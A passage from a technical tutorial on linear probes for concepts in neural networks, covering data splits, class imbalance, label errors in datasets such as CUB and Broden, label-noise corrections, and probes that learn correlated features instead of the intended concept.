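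Changing one concept alone is hard, even on a chessboard, where a program can alter one square at a time. If a player has the bishop pair and the program moves one bishop to the next square along the rank, both bishops are then on squares of the same colour. The label changes from 1 to 0 while the player's pieces stay the same. But a player can get two such bishops only by promoting a pawn to a bishop, which is very rare, so a probe might separate the positions by how unusual they are. Replacing the bishop with a knight gives a more natural position with the same material count, but also changes the number of bishops.

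### Keeping related inputs together

A random split assigns each input to the training or test set independently of the others. That works if the inputs are unrelated, but many datasets contain near-duplicates. For example, a photographer may upload five frames of the same bird taken seconds apart. If the split puts 80% of photographs in the training set, each of those frames that lands in the test set has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one near-duplicate in the training set.

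A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a training photograph and recognise a near-duplicate in the test set without learning anything about birds' bellies. If 30% of the test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the probe is right on all of these and on 70% of the rest, it scores 79%, but it would be right only 70% of the time on birds it wasn't trained on.

Splitting the data by group avoids this problem, because all frames of one bird then go into the same set. For chess, the group can be the game, because consecutive positions differ by one move and often have the same material label. For text, the group can be the source document or the template.

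Species are a more difficult case. Suppose a layer's activations identify a bird's species and nothing else about it, and 90% of the photographs of each species have the same label for "yellow belly visible". With a random split, a probe can learn each species' usual label and score 90%. If the researchers reserve whole species for the test set, the probe hasn't learned their usual labels and can only guess, which gives about 50% on a balanced set.

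CUB's own split has to put every species in both the training and test sets because it is meant to test networks that name species. If researchers keep that split for a probe, the probe's accuracy will reflect whatever it can infer about the concept from the species.

A low score on new species doesn't prove that the probe was only recognising species. The network may represent yellow bellies differently for warblers and orioles, so a probe trained on warblers would fail on orioles even though the network represents yellow bellies in both. Both scores are therefore worth reporting. Researchers can also take equal numbers of positives and negatives from each species, so that species no longer predicts the label. From a species with 40 visible yellow bellies and 20 hidden ones, they would take 20 of each. But the negatives would then all be birds behind leaves or seen from behind, so the probe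 could learn to detect leaves or viewing angle instead of yellow bellies.

Matched pairs need to stay together for the opposite reason: a random split tends to lower the probe's score. If one member of a pair is in the training set with the label 0, a probe that has memorised it will probably give the other member a 0 as well, when the correct label is 1.

### Balanced classes and rare concepts

In CUB, a probe that always outputs 0 for "yellow belly" is right on about 86% of photographs. On a balanced test set, such a probe would be right on 50% for any concept, which makes accuracies easy to interpret and compare across concepts. However, keeping only as many negatives as positives means discarding 8,404 of the 10,096 negatives for "yellow belly". Schnoor and colleagues don't consider this much of a restriction, since examples without a concept are usually easy to get.

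As with human annotators, a high accuracy says little about how often the probe's 1s are right when the concept is rare. Write π for the share of inputs that have the concept, t for the share of positives that the probe marks 1, and f for the share of negatives that it wrongly marks 1. The share of its 1s that are correct, called precision, is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

A probe with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has an accuracy of 90% on a balanced set. Its precision varies widely:

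| Share of inputs with the concept | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 90% |
| 14.4% (yellow belly in CUB) | 60% |
| 2.3% (blue belly in CUB) | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

If someone used this probe to monitor a language model for a concept that occurs in one text in a thousand, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. That share could be higher in practice, because the false positive rate f depends on the negatives. For example, a probe that wrongly marks 10% of random birds may mark half of all birds with yellow heads.

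The probe's cut-off causes part of the problem. A logistic probe, a common kind of linear probe, estimates the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present, and training on balanced data sets the starting odds to even. If the concept is rarer in use but the positives and negatives are otherwise the same kinds of inputs, researchers can correct the score by adding ln(π / (1 − π)). For blue bellies this is about −3.75, so a photograph needs an uncorrected score above 3.75, instead of 0, to be labelled 1. The correction removes many false alarms but also makes the probe miss more blue bellies. Reports of probes meant for practical use should therefore give t and f separately, along with the share of inputs that have the concept.

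### How many examples a probe needs

In the study for which they relabelled part of CUB, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. They probed eight networks trained on six image datasets.

| Dataset | Probed model | Concepts | Test examples per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Vision Transformer | 11 colours, shapes, patterns and textures | 100 |
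| DeepFashion (clothes) | ResNet-101 | 11 clothing attributes | 200 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 | 10 animals and vehicles | 1,000 |
| CUB (birds) | ResNet-50 | 11 bird attributes | 100 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | MobileNetV2 | 10 features of signs | 200 |
| XTRAINS (drawn trains) | three small VGG networks | 11 features of trains | 1,000 |

They used five types of probe. Two were linear, based on logistic regression and ridge regression. The third was a set of decision trees, and the fourth was a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The fifth, a "mapping network", was a similar network that also searches the model's layers for the most useful units. They repeated every measurement five times with different balanced samples and averaged the results.

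They call a concept relevant if knowing about it can help with the model's task, as a yellow belly helps to identify a hooded warbler. For relevant concepts, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250, it averaged 97.3% of the highest value they measured. Concepts that weren't relevant needed more examples, and the probes still did considerably worse on them. Enlarging the networks gives a probe more activations to fit with the same number of examples, but accuracy rose slightly on the traffic signs and trains, the only datasets where they tried it.

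The 97.3% sounds a little better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the highest accuracy is 90%, then 97.3% of it is about 87.6%, so the probe achieves about 94% of the possible improvement over guessing. That is still very good for 250 labels. But all the concepts were visible features of images, such as colours, shapes and objects, and a concept like "ambition" may need far more labels.

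Researchers often don't know whether a concept is relevant to the network, and may be probing to find out. A low score with 250 examples could then mean that the network lacks the information or that the probe needs more data. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples helps. If the curve is still rising, it is too early to conclude that the network lacks the information.

### Reusing the network's own training inputs

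Researchers usually train probes on inputs that the network wasn't trained on. They worry that the network may have partly memorised its training inputs and so produce unusual activations for them. A probe trained on those activations would then do worse on new inputs.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues varied the share of the probe's training inputs that came from the network's own training set. The probe's accuracy on fresh inputs barely changed, even when all its training inputs were reused. The fitted line had a very slight downward slope that wasn't significantly different from zero. The researchers caution that reuse could have effects that test accuracy doesn't reveal.

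The experiment covered only the traffic-sign and train networks, because the others either had no unused training images left or had learned from images unrelated to the probe's. Those networks were right on 98% and 99% of their own test images, so they generalize almost perfectly to new images. The clothing network, which was right on about 60%, might be a harder test, because networks that do much better on their training images than on new ones are the most likely to treat the two differently.

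### The same network, explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the whole probe dataset while keeping the network and the explanation method the same. Their network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which have labels for objects and their parts.

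One method predicts the network's answer from the list of objects in the picture. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, finds the concept that best matches each unit of the network. It gave very different concepts with the two datasets for about half of the 123 units compared (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). For example, it labelled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

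The researchers also trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. A picture with the concept scored higher than one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The two vectors might still sort pictures the same way. If two units always have equal activations, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical outputs, although their cosine similarity is 0. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is more informative than measuring cosine similarity. Konz and colleagues mention in a footnote that they began with concepts from Broden, a larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, but found that the probes didn't generalise well to ImageNet photographs.

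Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because Pascal and ADE20k contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how much each dataset differs from the network's training data, they replaced the network's last layer with one trained on that dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer matched the original prediction for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Pascal's lower figure may be partly due to its having only half as many images.

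Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in a single setting, so the size of the effect could differ for other networks. Both Nicolson and colleagues and Wenkmann and Garreau cite the result as a known weakness of concept vectors, then study variation from two other sources, the choice of layer and the random examples.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few large datasets have concept labels. One could instead label some of the training data, but they fear this could lead to overfitting. The reuse experiment makes overfitting less of a worry, at least for networks that do well on new inputs. For a simple visual concept, a few hundred labels might be enough.

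## Finding wrong labels and measuring what they do to a probe

A few hundred labels are enough only if most of them are right. Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels. Researchers can check a sample to estimate how many are wrong, then work out how much those errors are likely to harm the probe.

### Checking a sample from each class

An audit needs separate samples from the inputs labelled 1 and the inputs labelled 0. A single random sample would contain too few positives for a rare concept: 500 random photographs from CUB would include only about a dozen that workers marked "blue belly". Someone relabels both samples by the written definition, ideally without seeing the old labels, and the researchers count the wrong labels in each. If a share r of n sampled labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

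1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues audited 11 randomly chosen CUB attributes in this way, using the field guide from which the dataset's creators had taken the attributes. They labelled an attribute present only if it was visible in the photograph. The table gives their counts for five attributes and for all 11 together. (The sample sizes follow from their totals after relabelling.)

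| Attribute | Marked present, sampled | Of these, wrong | Marked absent, sampled | Of these, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped head | 499 | 234 (47%) | 500 | 59 (12%) |
| White crown | 500 | 259 (52%) | 505 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Blue belly | 271 | 130 (48%) | 306 | 0 |
| Yellow belly | 507 | 151 (30%) | 503 | 15 (3%) |
| Hooked seabird bill | 751 | 153 (20%) | 753 | 31 (4%) |
| All 11 attributes | 5,361 | 1,808 (34%) | 5,549 | 149 (3%) |

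They report that 18.2% of the labels were wrong and that 93.4% of the errors marked an absent attribute as present. Those figures match an unweighted average over the 11 attributes. Pooling all the photographs gives 17.9% and 92.4%, because attributes with larger samples then count for more.

For yellow belly, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points on the 30% and 1.5 points on the 3%. For blue belly, the researchers relabelled every photograph that workers had marked present, so the 48% has no sampling error. They found no wrong labels in their sample of negatives. The formula gives a margin of zero there, which can't be right, but a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n, or about 1%. CUB has 11,517 photographs not marked "blue belly", so workers could have missed more than 110 blue bellies, compared with the 141 that the audit confirmed.

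The 18% applies to samples in which about half of the labels are positive. If we weight each class by its real size in CUB, about 5% of the labels for these attributes are wrong, and about half of those errors are attributes that workers missed. Striped heads account for more than 40% of the missed attributes. A probe dataset usually has equal numbers of positives and negatives, so 18% is the better estimate of its error rate.

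Some of these errors may be differences of definition. A worker who recognised the species and marked a hidden belly yellow was wrong by the visibility rule but would have been right by the species rule. The relabelling can also contain mistakes. The procedure takes positives and negatives in separate batches, so the relabeller may have known the old labels, and it doesn't include a second opinion. A relabeller who is wrong 3% of the time would report errors in 3% of a set of perfect labels, which is the same as the error rate found among CUB's negatives.

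A less systematic check found problems in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a version that other researchers had repackaged as cropped images, with 170 concepts. Their early results were inconsistent, so they tested how well SigLIP, a vision-language model, separated each concept's positive images from its negative ones. They found wrong labels when they looked at the images for the worst-performing concepts, although they had expected to find concepts that SigLIP couldn't recognise. They dropped 27 concepts, including "beak", "clock", "eyebrow" and "dining room".

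The 27 concepts are 16% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because Tokas and colleagues inspected only the concepts on which SigLIP did badly and give no error rate for any of them. Labels for the other 143 concepts could also contain errors, especially errors that SigLIP would make too. Many of the 27 are small parts of things, such as eyes, knobs and handles, so the errors may come from the cropping rather than the original annotations.

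### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose a labeller marks a present concept as absent with probability a, and an absent concept as present with probability b. Let p be the probability that the concept is present, given an input's activations. The input gets the label 1 if the concept is present and the labeller notices it, or if it is absent and the labeller makes a mistake. The probability of a 1 is therefore

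q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b.

This assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on whether the concept is present, so labellers are as likely to miss a yellow belly in deep shade as in full sun.

A probe trained on these labels learns q instead of p, and outputs 1 when q is above 0.5. If a and b are equal and below one half, q is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so with enough data the errors don't move the boundary. (A linear probe may not be able to reproduce q accurately, in which case its boundary can move anyway.) If the rates differ, the boundary moves to

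p = (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b).

We can estimate both rates for "yellow belly" in CUB from the audit. Workers marked a yellow belly as present in 1,692 photographs and absent in 10,096. Based on the audit's error rates, about 504 of the "present" labels and 301 of the "absent" labels are wrong, so about 1,489 photographs really show a yellow belly. Workers missed 301 of them, so a is about 0.20. They marked 504 of the remaining 10,299 as yellow, so b is about 0.05. The boundary is then at p = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. If the activations make a yellow belly 55% likely, q is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.05, or about 0.46, and the probe outputs 0 although the belly is probably yellow.

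Balancing the classes changes these rates. In a set of 100 photographs marked present and 100 marked absent, about 70 of the first group and 3 of the second show a yellow belly, so a falls to 3/73, or 4%, and b rises to 30/127, or 24%. The boundary is now at about p = 0.365, which is also the share of photographs in this set that show a yellow belly (73 out of 200). The probe therefore outputs 1 whenever the activations make a yellow belly more likely than it was without them. That is the best rule for a test set with equal numbers of photographs with and without a yellow belly. The boundary always falls at the true share when half of the labels are 1, because q then averages 0.5. Balancing the training set by its faulty labels therefore cancels the shift, provided that the test set is balanced by the true labels.

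The direction of the concept vector can also survive. Write α for the share of labelled positives that are wrong and β for the share of labelled negatives that are wrong. If the wrongly labelled inputs are typical of their true class, the average activations of the labelled positives are μ⁺ − αv, and those of the labelled negatives are μ⁻ + βv, where v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the correct vector. Their difference is

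(1 − α − β)v.

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. For "yellow belly", it shrinks to 1 − 0.30 − 0.03, or 67%, of its original length. Random variation between photographs doesn't shrink with it, so the researchers would need a little over twice as many examples to find the direction just as precisely.

All this depends on the assumption about errors, which often fails. Suppose that most of the photographs wrongly marked as showing a yellow belly are of yellow-bellied species seen from behind. Their activations resemble those of the real positives in everything that identifies the species. The labels then separate yellow-bellied species from other species better than they separate visible yellow bellies from hidden ones, so the vector shifts towards a direction that distinguishes species. More photographs with the same kind of error would only give a more precise estimate of the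 wrong direction.

### What they do to the test score

Errors in the test labels change the measured accuracy even if they leave the probe alone. Suppose 10% of the test labels are wrong at random and the probe's true accuracy is 95%. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

A researcher who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation: (0.86 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.95.

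The correction works only if the probe and the labeller make their mistakes independently. More generally, let e be the share of wrong test labels and r the share of those wrong labels that the probe reproduces. Where a label is right, matching it and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, they are opposites. So

measured accuracy − true accuracy = er − e(1 − r) = e(2r − 1).

A probe's score is too high whenever it reproduces more than half of the wrong labels. Here are two probes tested on the same labels, 10% of which are wrong:

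| Probe | True accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes its own mistakes | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Copies the labeller's mistakes | 88% | 100% | 98% |

The worse probe wins by 12 points, as could happen if both it and the labeller go by the bird's species.

When a concept is rare, most of a good labeller's positives can be wrong, as with the two annotators earlier. Suppose 2% of 10,000 texts express ambition, and the labeller correctly labels 95% of the texts that do and 95% of the texts that don't. It marks 190 of the 200 ambitious texts as positive, but also 490 of the other 9,800, so only 190 of its 680 positives (28%) are right. Balancing the classes then raises the share of errors in the whole dataset.

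Only 10 of the 9,320 negative labels are wrong, and the labeller was right 95% of the time overall. But in a balanced probe dataset drawn from these labels, 36% of the labels are wrong. A perfect detector of ambition would therefore score about 64% on a test set made the same way, and a reader could easily take that score as evidence that the network hardly represents the concept.

A second labeller, equally accurate and independent of the first, could improve this by checking only the 680 positives. Keeping the texts that both label 1 leaves about 181 ambitious texts and 25 others, so 88% of the remaining positives are right. If the second labeller makes the same mistakes as the first, the check removes none of them.

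### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can measure how label noise affects training by randomly flipping some of the labels they trust, training a probe on the result, and testing it on clean labels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did this for their eight image networks. Flipping 20% of the training labels reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms, so a probe with 90% accuracy would fall to about 82%. Accuracy fell much faster once more than 30% of the labels were wrong.

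They also trained probes on CUB's original labels, 18.2% of which were wrong, and accuracy fell by 13.1%. They say the drop was larger because the real errors aren't random and mainly affect the positives.

CUB's errors more likely did extra harm because they depend on what is in the photograph, as with hidden bellies or confusing colours. Their uneven split between the classes probably doesn't explain it alone. In a balanced set, α + β is twice the overall error rate, however the errors divide between the classes. The concept vector would keep about 64% of its length with CUB's errors and 60% with the random flips, so CUB's errors should have done slightly less harm.

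The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the 9.3% is an average over all the networks, while the 13.1% comes from the CUB network alone, which might also lose more than average from random flips. The paper is also unclear about whether the researchers tested these probes on the original labels as well. If they did, wrong test labels could explain the whole drop. With 18.2% random errors, a probe with 90% accuracy would score about 75%, a relative fall of 16%, even with perfect training.

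In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean.

They mainly asked whether sparse autoencoders help. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. If some feature already matched the concept, wrong labels might have less effect on a probe that used it. On average, though, probes that used these features did no better than ordinary logistic regression at any level of label noise.

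In their experiments with few training examples or unbalanced classes, the researchers picked the best method on a validation set. In the label noise experiments, the validation labels had been flipped too, so they fixed one method of each kind in advance. When fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random, a noisy validation set still ranks probes correctly on average, but the differences between them shrink and are easier to miss. If a probe can learn to reproduce the errors, the ranking may be wrong.

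Kantamneni and colleagues also came across real label errors in CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They read sentences that CoLA labels grammatical but their probes marked ungrammatical, and many were ungrammatical. They then used three language models to label 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

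The true error rate is probably lower than this 25%. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so many of the supposed errors may be mistakes by the language models.

The probes matched the language models' majority about as often as the labels they had learned from did. On the sentences where CoLA's label and the majority differed, a probe using a single autoencoder feature matched the majority most often and logistic regression least often. This may be because a probe with only one feature has little capacity to learn the labeller's mistakes. But the single-feature probe's overall accuracy was about the same as the others', so it must have done somewhat worse on the sentences where CoLA's label and the majority agreed.

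Wrong labels affect the network itself, not just a probe, in concept bottleneck models like the one from Koh and colleagues, which names the species from predicted concepts. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained such models on CUB after flipping each concept label with a fixed probability. About 23% of the 112 concepts lost more accuracy than the average over all of them, and the paper calls these concepts "susceptible".

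| Labels flipped | Accuracy on all concepts | On susceptible concepts | On the other concepts | Accuracy on species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 96.5% | – | – | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% | 4.0% |

Average accuracy over all concepts doesn't show most of the damage. At 40% noise, the models still got 85% of the concept labels right but identified hardly any birds. Even when the researchers corrected every concept by hand, those models named only 53.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 99.8% for models trained on unflipped labels. The noise had therefore also damaged the step from concepts to species.

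Park and colleagues suggest that noise overwhelms rare concepts and that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. The first explanation seems more plausible, because they flipped the labels at random, regardless of what the photographs showed. Most of the concepts are rare, so a model that defaults to "absent" will be right about nearly all the concepts a bird lacks and wrong about many that it has. That would explain how accuracy on the susceptible concepts could fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

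Their 0% also means only that the researchers flipped no labels. They followed Koh and colleagues' setup, so the starting labels were probably the species-level ones, which mark a yellow belly as visible even when it is hidden.

### Remedies and what they assume

| Remedy | What it requires | What it assumes | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling | People's time | The new labels are better than the old ones | Borderline cases |
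| Confident learning | Predicted probabilities for every input | Errors depend on the class, and the predictions are mostly right | Errors that the predicting model shares with the labeller |
| Noise-corrected loss | Estimates of a and b | Errors depend only on the true class | Errors linked to other features of the input |
| Clean test labels, noisy training labels | A few hundred careful labels | Enough signal survives in the training labels | Why a score is low |

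Relabelling doesn't require assumptions about the pattern of the errors, but it takes the most work. An audit shows where to start. For the CUB attributes, relabelling only the positives in a balanced dataset would remove 92% of the errors with half the work of relabelling everything. This would help little if the labeller mostly missed the concept, because those errors are among the negatives.

Confident learning reduces the work by flagging the labels most likely to be wrong. Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang describe it in "Confident Learning" (2021). A classifier predicts the probability of each label for every input, without having trained on that input. For each label, the method then averages the probability the classifier gave that label across the inputs that carry it. Suppose the average for photographs labelled "absent" is 0.80. A photograph labelled "present" is a suspect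 if it gets 0.90 for "absent", which is above that average, but not if it gets 0.60. The method counts the suspects to estimate how often each label is wrong.

Using a probe on the network under study to find suspect labels can inflate the probe's score, because the suspects are the labels that differ from its predictions. Suppose the probe disagrees with 150 of 1,000 test labels. If the researchers delete all 150, the probe scores 100% whatever the network represents. If they check the 150 by hand and find 60 wrong labels, the corrected score is 91%. Even that may be too high, because they haven't checked the other 850 labels, and the probe and the label may both be wrong on some of those. They can check a random sample of the 850 too, or use an unrelated model to find the suspects.

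A noise-corrected loss accounts for wrong labels during training without changing them. "Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise" (2017), by Giorgio Patrini and colleagues, describes one version. The probe predicts p, the researchers convert it to q with the formula above, and the training compares q with the recorded label. Suppose the probe gives p = 0.02 for a photograph labelled 1 in the balanced yellow-belly set, where a = 0.04 and b = 0.24. The usual penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. After the correction, q is about 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.4, because wrong 1s are common in this set. A wrong 1 therefore has much less influence on the probe.

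The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of a and b, which have to come from an audit of the same dataset. The correction also undoes the helpful shift of the boundary when the dataset was balanced using faulty labels. The researchers should therefore use a cutoff of 0.365 instead of 0.5 for this probe on a truly balanced test set.

Other training methods don't need the error rates. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes. At 20% noise, it raised their models' accuracy on the concepts from 91.6% to 92.5% and on species from 50.4% to 54.2%. But it helped almost as much on the concepts, and slightly more on species, when they flipped no labels, so it seems to improve these models' training in general more than it counters noise.

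*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual loss with one based on preferences between sets of concept labels. With 10% to 40% of the training labels flipped, models trained this way were always best or second best at ranking inputs with a concept above inputs without it. Both studies flipped labels at random, so neither result shows how well the methods would work with errors like those in CUB.

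Researchers who can afford to check only a few hundred labels are usually best off checking those in the test set. With 200 clean test labels, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the estimate requires no assumptions about the errors in the training labels. A high score on clean labels is good evidence that the probe detects what the definition describes, on inputs like those in the test set. If the probe scores higher on the old labels for the same inputs than on the clean ones, it has reproduced more than half of the labeller's mistakes on those inputs.

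A low score on clean labels is harder to interpret, because either the network or the training labels could be the cause. One quick test is to flip another 10% of the training labels at random and retrain the probe. If its accuracy hardly changes, random errors probably aren't causing the low score. Errors that follow a pattern still could be, and researchers would have to relabel some of the training set as well to rule them out.

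## When the labels fit more than one concept

Even when concepts are well defined and every label is correct, the labels may not determine which concept a probe learns. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in a probe dataset also shows a field, and no other photograph does. Each photograph then gets the same label whether the concept is "shows a horse" or "shows a field", so the same training procedure produces the same probe for both.

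Philosophers call this problem underdetermination: the data fit more than one hypothesis. Two labelling functions c and c′ produce the same probe dataset whenever c(x) = c′(x) for every sampled input x, even if they differ on every other input. If the domain contains N inputs and n of them have labels, 2^(N−n) labelling functions fit those labels. Most of these functions assign the remaining labels arbitrarily, and no simple probe could compute them from the activations. The troublesome ones mark something else that the network represents, such as fields.

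### A detector of fields

Real collections are less extreme. Suppose that 45 of 50 horse photographs show a field, and so do 10 of 50 others.

| | Field | No field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 45 | 5 |
| No horse | 10 | 40 |

A probe that detects fields and ignores horses is right on 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 photographs. Neither testing it on new photographs from the same collection nor using a larger sample exposes the problem, because most of the horses in the collection stand in fields.

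A probe may rely on fields even if the network also represents horses. Suppose the activations contain imperfect evidence about the horse and clear evidence about the field, and the two are independent within each class. The most accurate probe combines both. A field multiplies the odds of a horse by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the absence of a field divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. The probe therefore outputs 1 for a horse on a beach only if the other evidence favours a horse by more than eight to one. Ignoring the field would lower the probe's accuracy on photographs like these, so training for accuracy can reduce concept alignment, the degree to which a probe detects the intended concept and not a correlated feature.

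### Horse detectors trained without horses

*Probing the Probes*, a 2025 study by Jacob Lysnæs-Larsen, Marte Eggen and Inga Strümke, tests how far correlated features can take a probe. The researchers used ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, and recorded activations from one block near its end. Their concepts were the 148 objects in Broden that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the picture. For each concept, such as "horse", they did the following:

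1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more images without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly marks 1.
3. Train a new probe with these 50 false positives as its "positives" and the original 50 horse-free images as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with a horse and 100 without.

The new probe has never had a training image that Broden labels "horse". Averaged over the 148 concepts, such probes were still right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. That is 24 of the 31 percentage points by which the ordinary probes beat guessing. (The paper's pseudocode names the whole pool of extra images in step 3 instead of the false positives. A probe trained that way would be separating two random sets of horse-free images and should score about 50%, so this is presumably a slip.)

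The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features.

Pictures of what the probes detect support this. An image the researchers generated to match the vector for "car" contained what looked like vegetation and stretches of road. These features became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the part that the vector shared with its false-positive counterpart. Many probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there suggests that the picture was taken outdoors.

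### Three measures of alignment

*Probing the Probes* proposes three measures to report alongside accuracy.

Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random pictures that lack the concept. For example, a probe that recognizes horses by the fields around them will miss a horse shown in a kitchen.

A linear probe's score is a sum of weighted activations, and in this network each activation belongs to a position in the picture. The researchers add up the weighted activations at each position and keep the positive totals. The segmentation score is the share of these totals that falls inside the horse's outline.

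Robustness to augmentation measures how little the probe reacts to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change alters the activations by Δz, and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the score is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

It equals 1 if the changes are all at right angles to the vector, and 0 if they lie exactly along it.

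The researchers applied the measures to several kinds of probe. Segmentation probes learn to predict the object's outline, position by position. Pooled probes first sum each channel over all positions, so they can't give the same feature different weights in different places.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
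| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Ordinary probes are barely better than guessing when the background is random. Pooling improves them on every measure in the table. Segmentation probes are the best aligned but the worst at detecting whether the object is present in a normal photograph.

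More training examples helped the ordinary probes but not the difference of averages. In the horse example, 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives show a field, so the difference between the averages contains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 times whatever a field adds to the activations, however many photographs there are. An ordinary probe can learn from the few horses on beaches and give the field less weight.

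None of the three measures is easy to interpret on its own. The network may represent a cut-out horse in a kitchen poorly because the picture is so odd. If a probe normally gets part of its score from the field, removing the field can push every horse's score below the cut-off, even though horses still score higher than other things. A probe that spread its positive contributions evenly over the picture would get a segmentation score equal to the share of the picture that the object fills, so this score has no natural zero. Units this late in the network can also draw on most of the photograph, so an activation at the horse's position may carry information about the field.

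Robustness has the most serious problem, because a meaningless random vector would have an expected robustness above 0.99, higher than the ordinary probes' 0.94. This block of ResNet50 produces about 100,000 numbers for a standard image, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given change. The measure is useful only for comparing probes that have already been shown to detect the concept.

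### What the false positives establish

The comparison of 74% with 81% shows that a probe with respectable accuracy may not be detecting its concept. For several reasons, we can't tell from this comparison how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features.

The false positives are selected because the ordinary probe scores them above its cut-off. It scores all the original negatives below the cut-off, so the two sets differ along its vector by construction. A new probe trained to separate them will tend to point the same way, even if the ordinary probe is well aligned. "Sink" and "toilet" are not a fair comparison because neither probe was used to select the other's training images. A better comparison would train a probe on random labels, put it through the same steps, and measure how similar the two resulting vectors are.

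False positives can also share real features of the concept. A cow has four legs and a long face, and a probe trained on cows might mistake horses for cows because of these features rather than the grass. The false positives the researchers show for "dog" seem to share features of living animals. The study counts a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept but isn't necessary for it, so a cow's legs count as spurious, as the grass does.

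Some of the false positives may be mislabelled images that do show the concept. Tokas and colleagues found wrong labels in a version of Broden, and such errors tend to be more common among false positives. Suppose that 5% of the images labelled horse-free do show a horse, and that the ordinary probe marks 80% of those and 19% of the rest as horses. About 18% of the false positives would then show a horse. If only 1% of the images labelled horse-free showed one, the figure would be about 4%.

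The study also covers only one network and mainly one layer, and 100 training images barely constrain the direction of a probe with 100,000 weights. Probes trained on thousands of examples might be better aligned. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only linear probes and only objects that someone can outline, which excludes abstract concepts such as "ambition".

One of their own results shows that the vectors don't just detect scenery. ImageNet has 117 dog breeds among its classes. A small step along the vector for "dog" raised the network's output for these breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

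### Controls, and what each can detect

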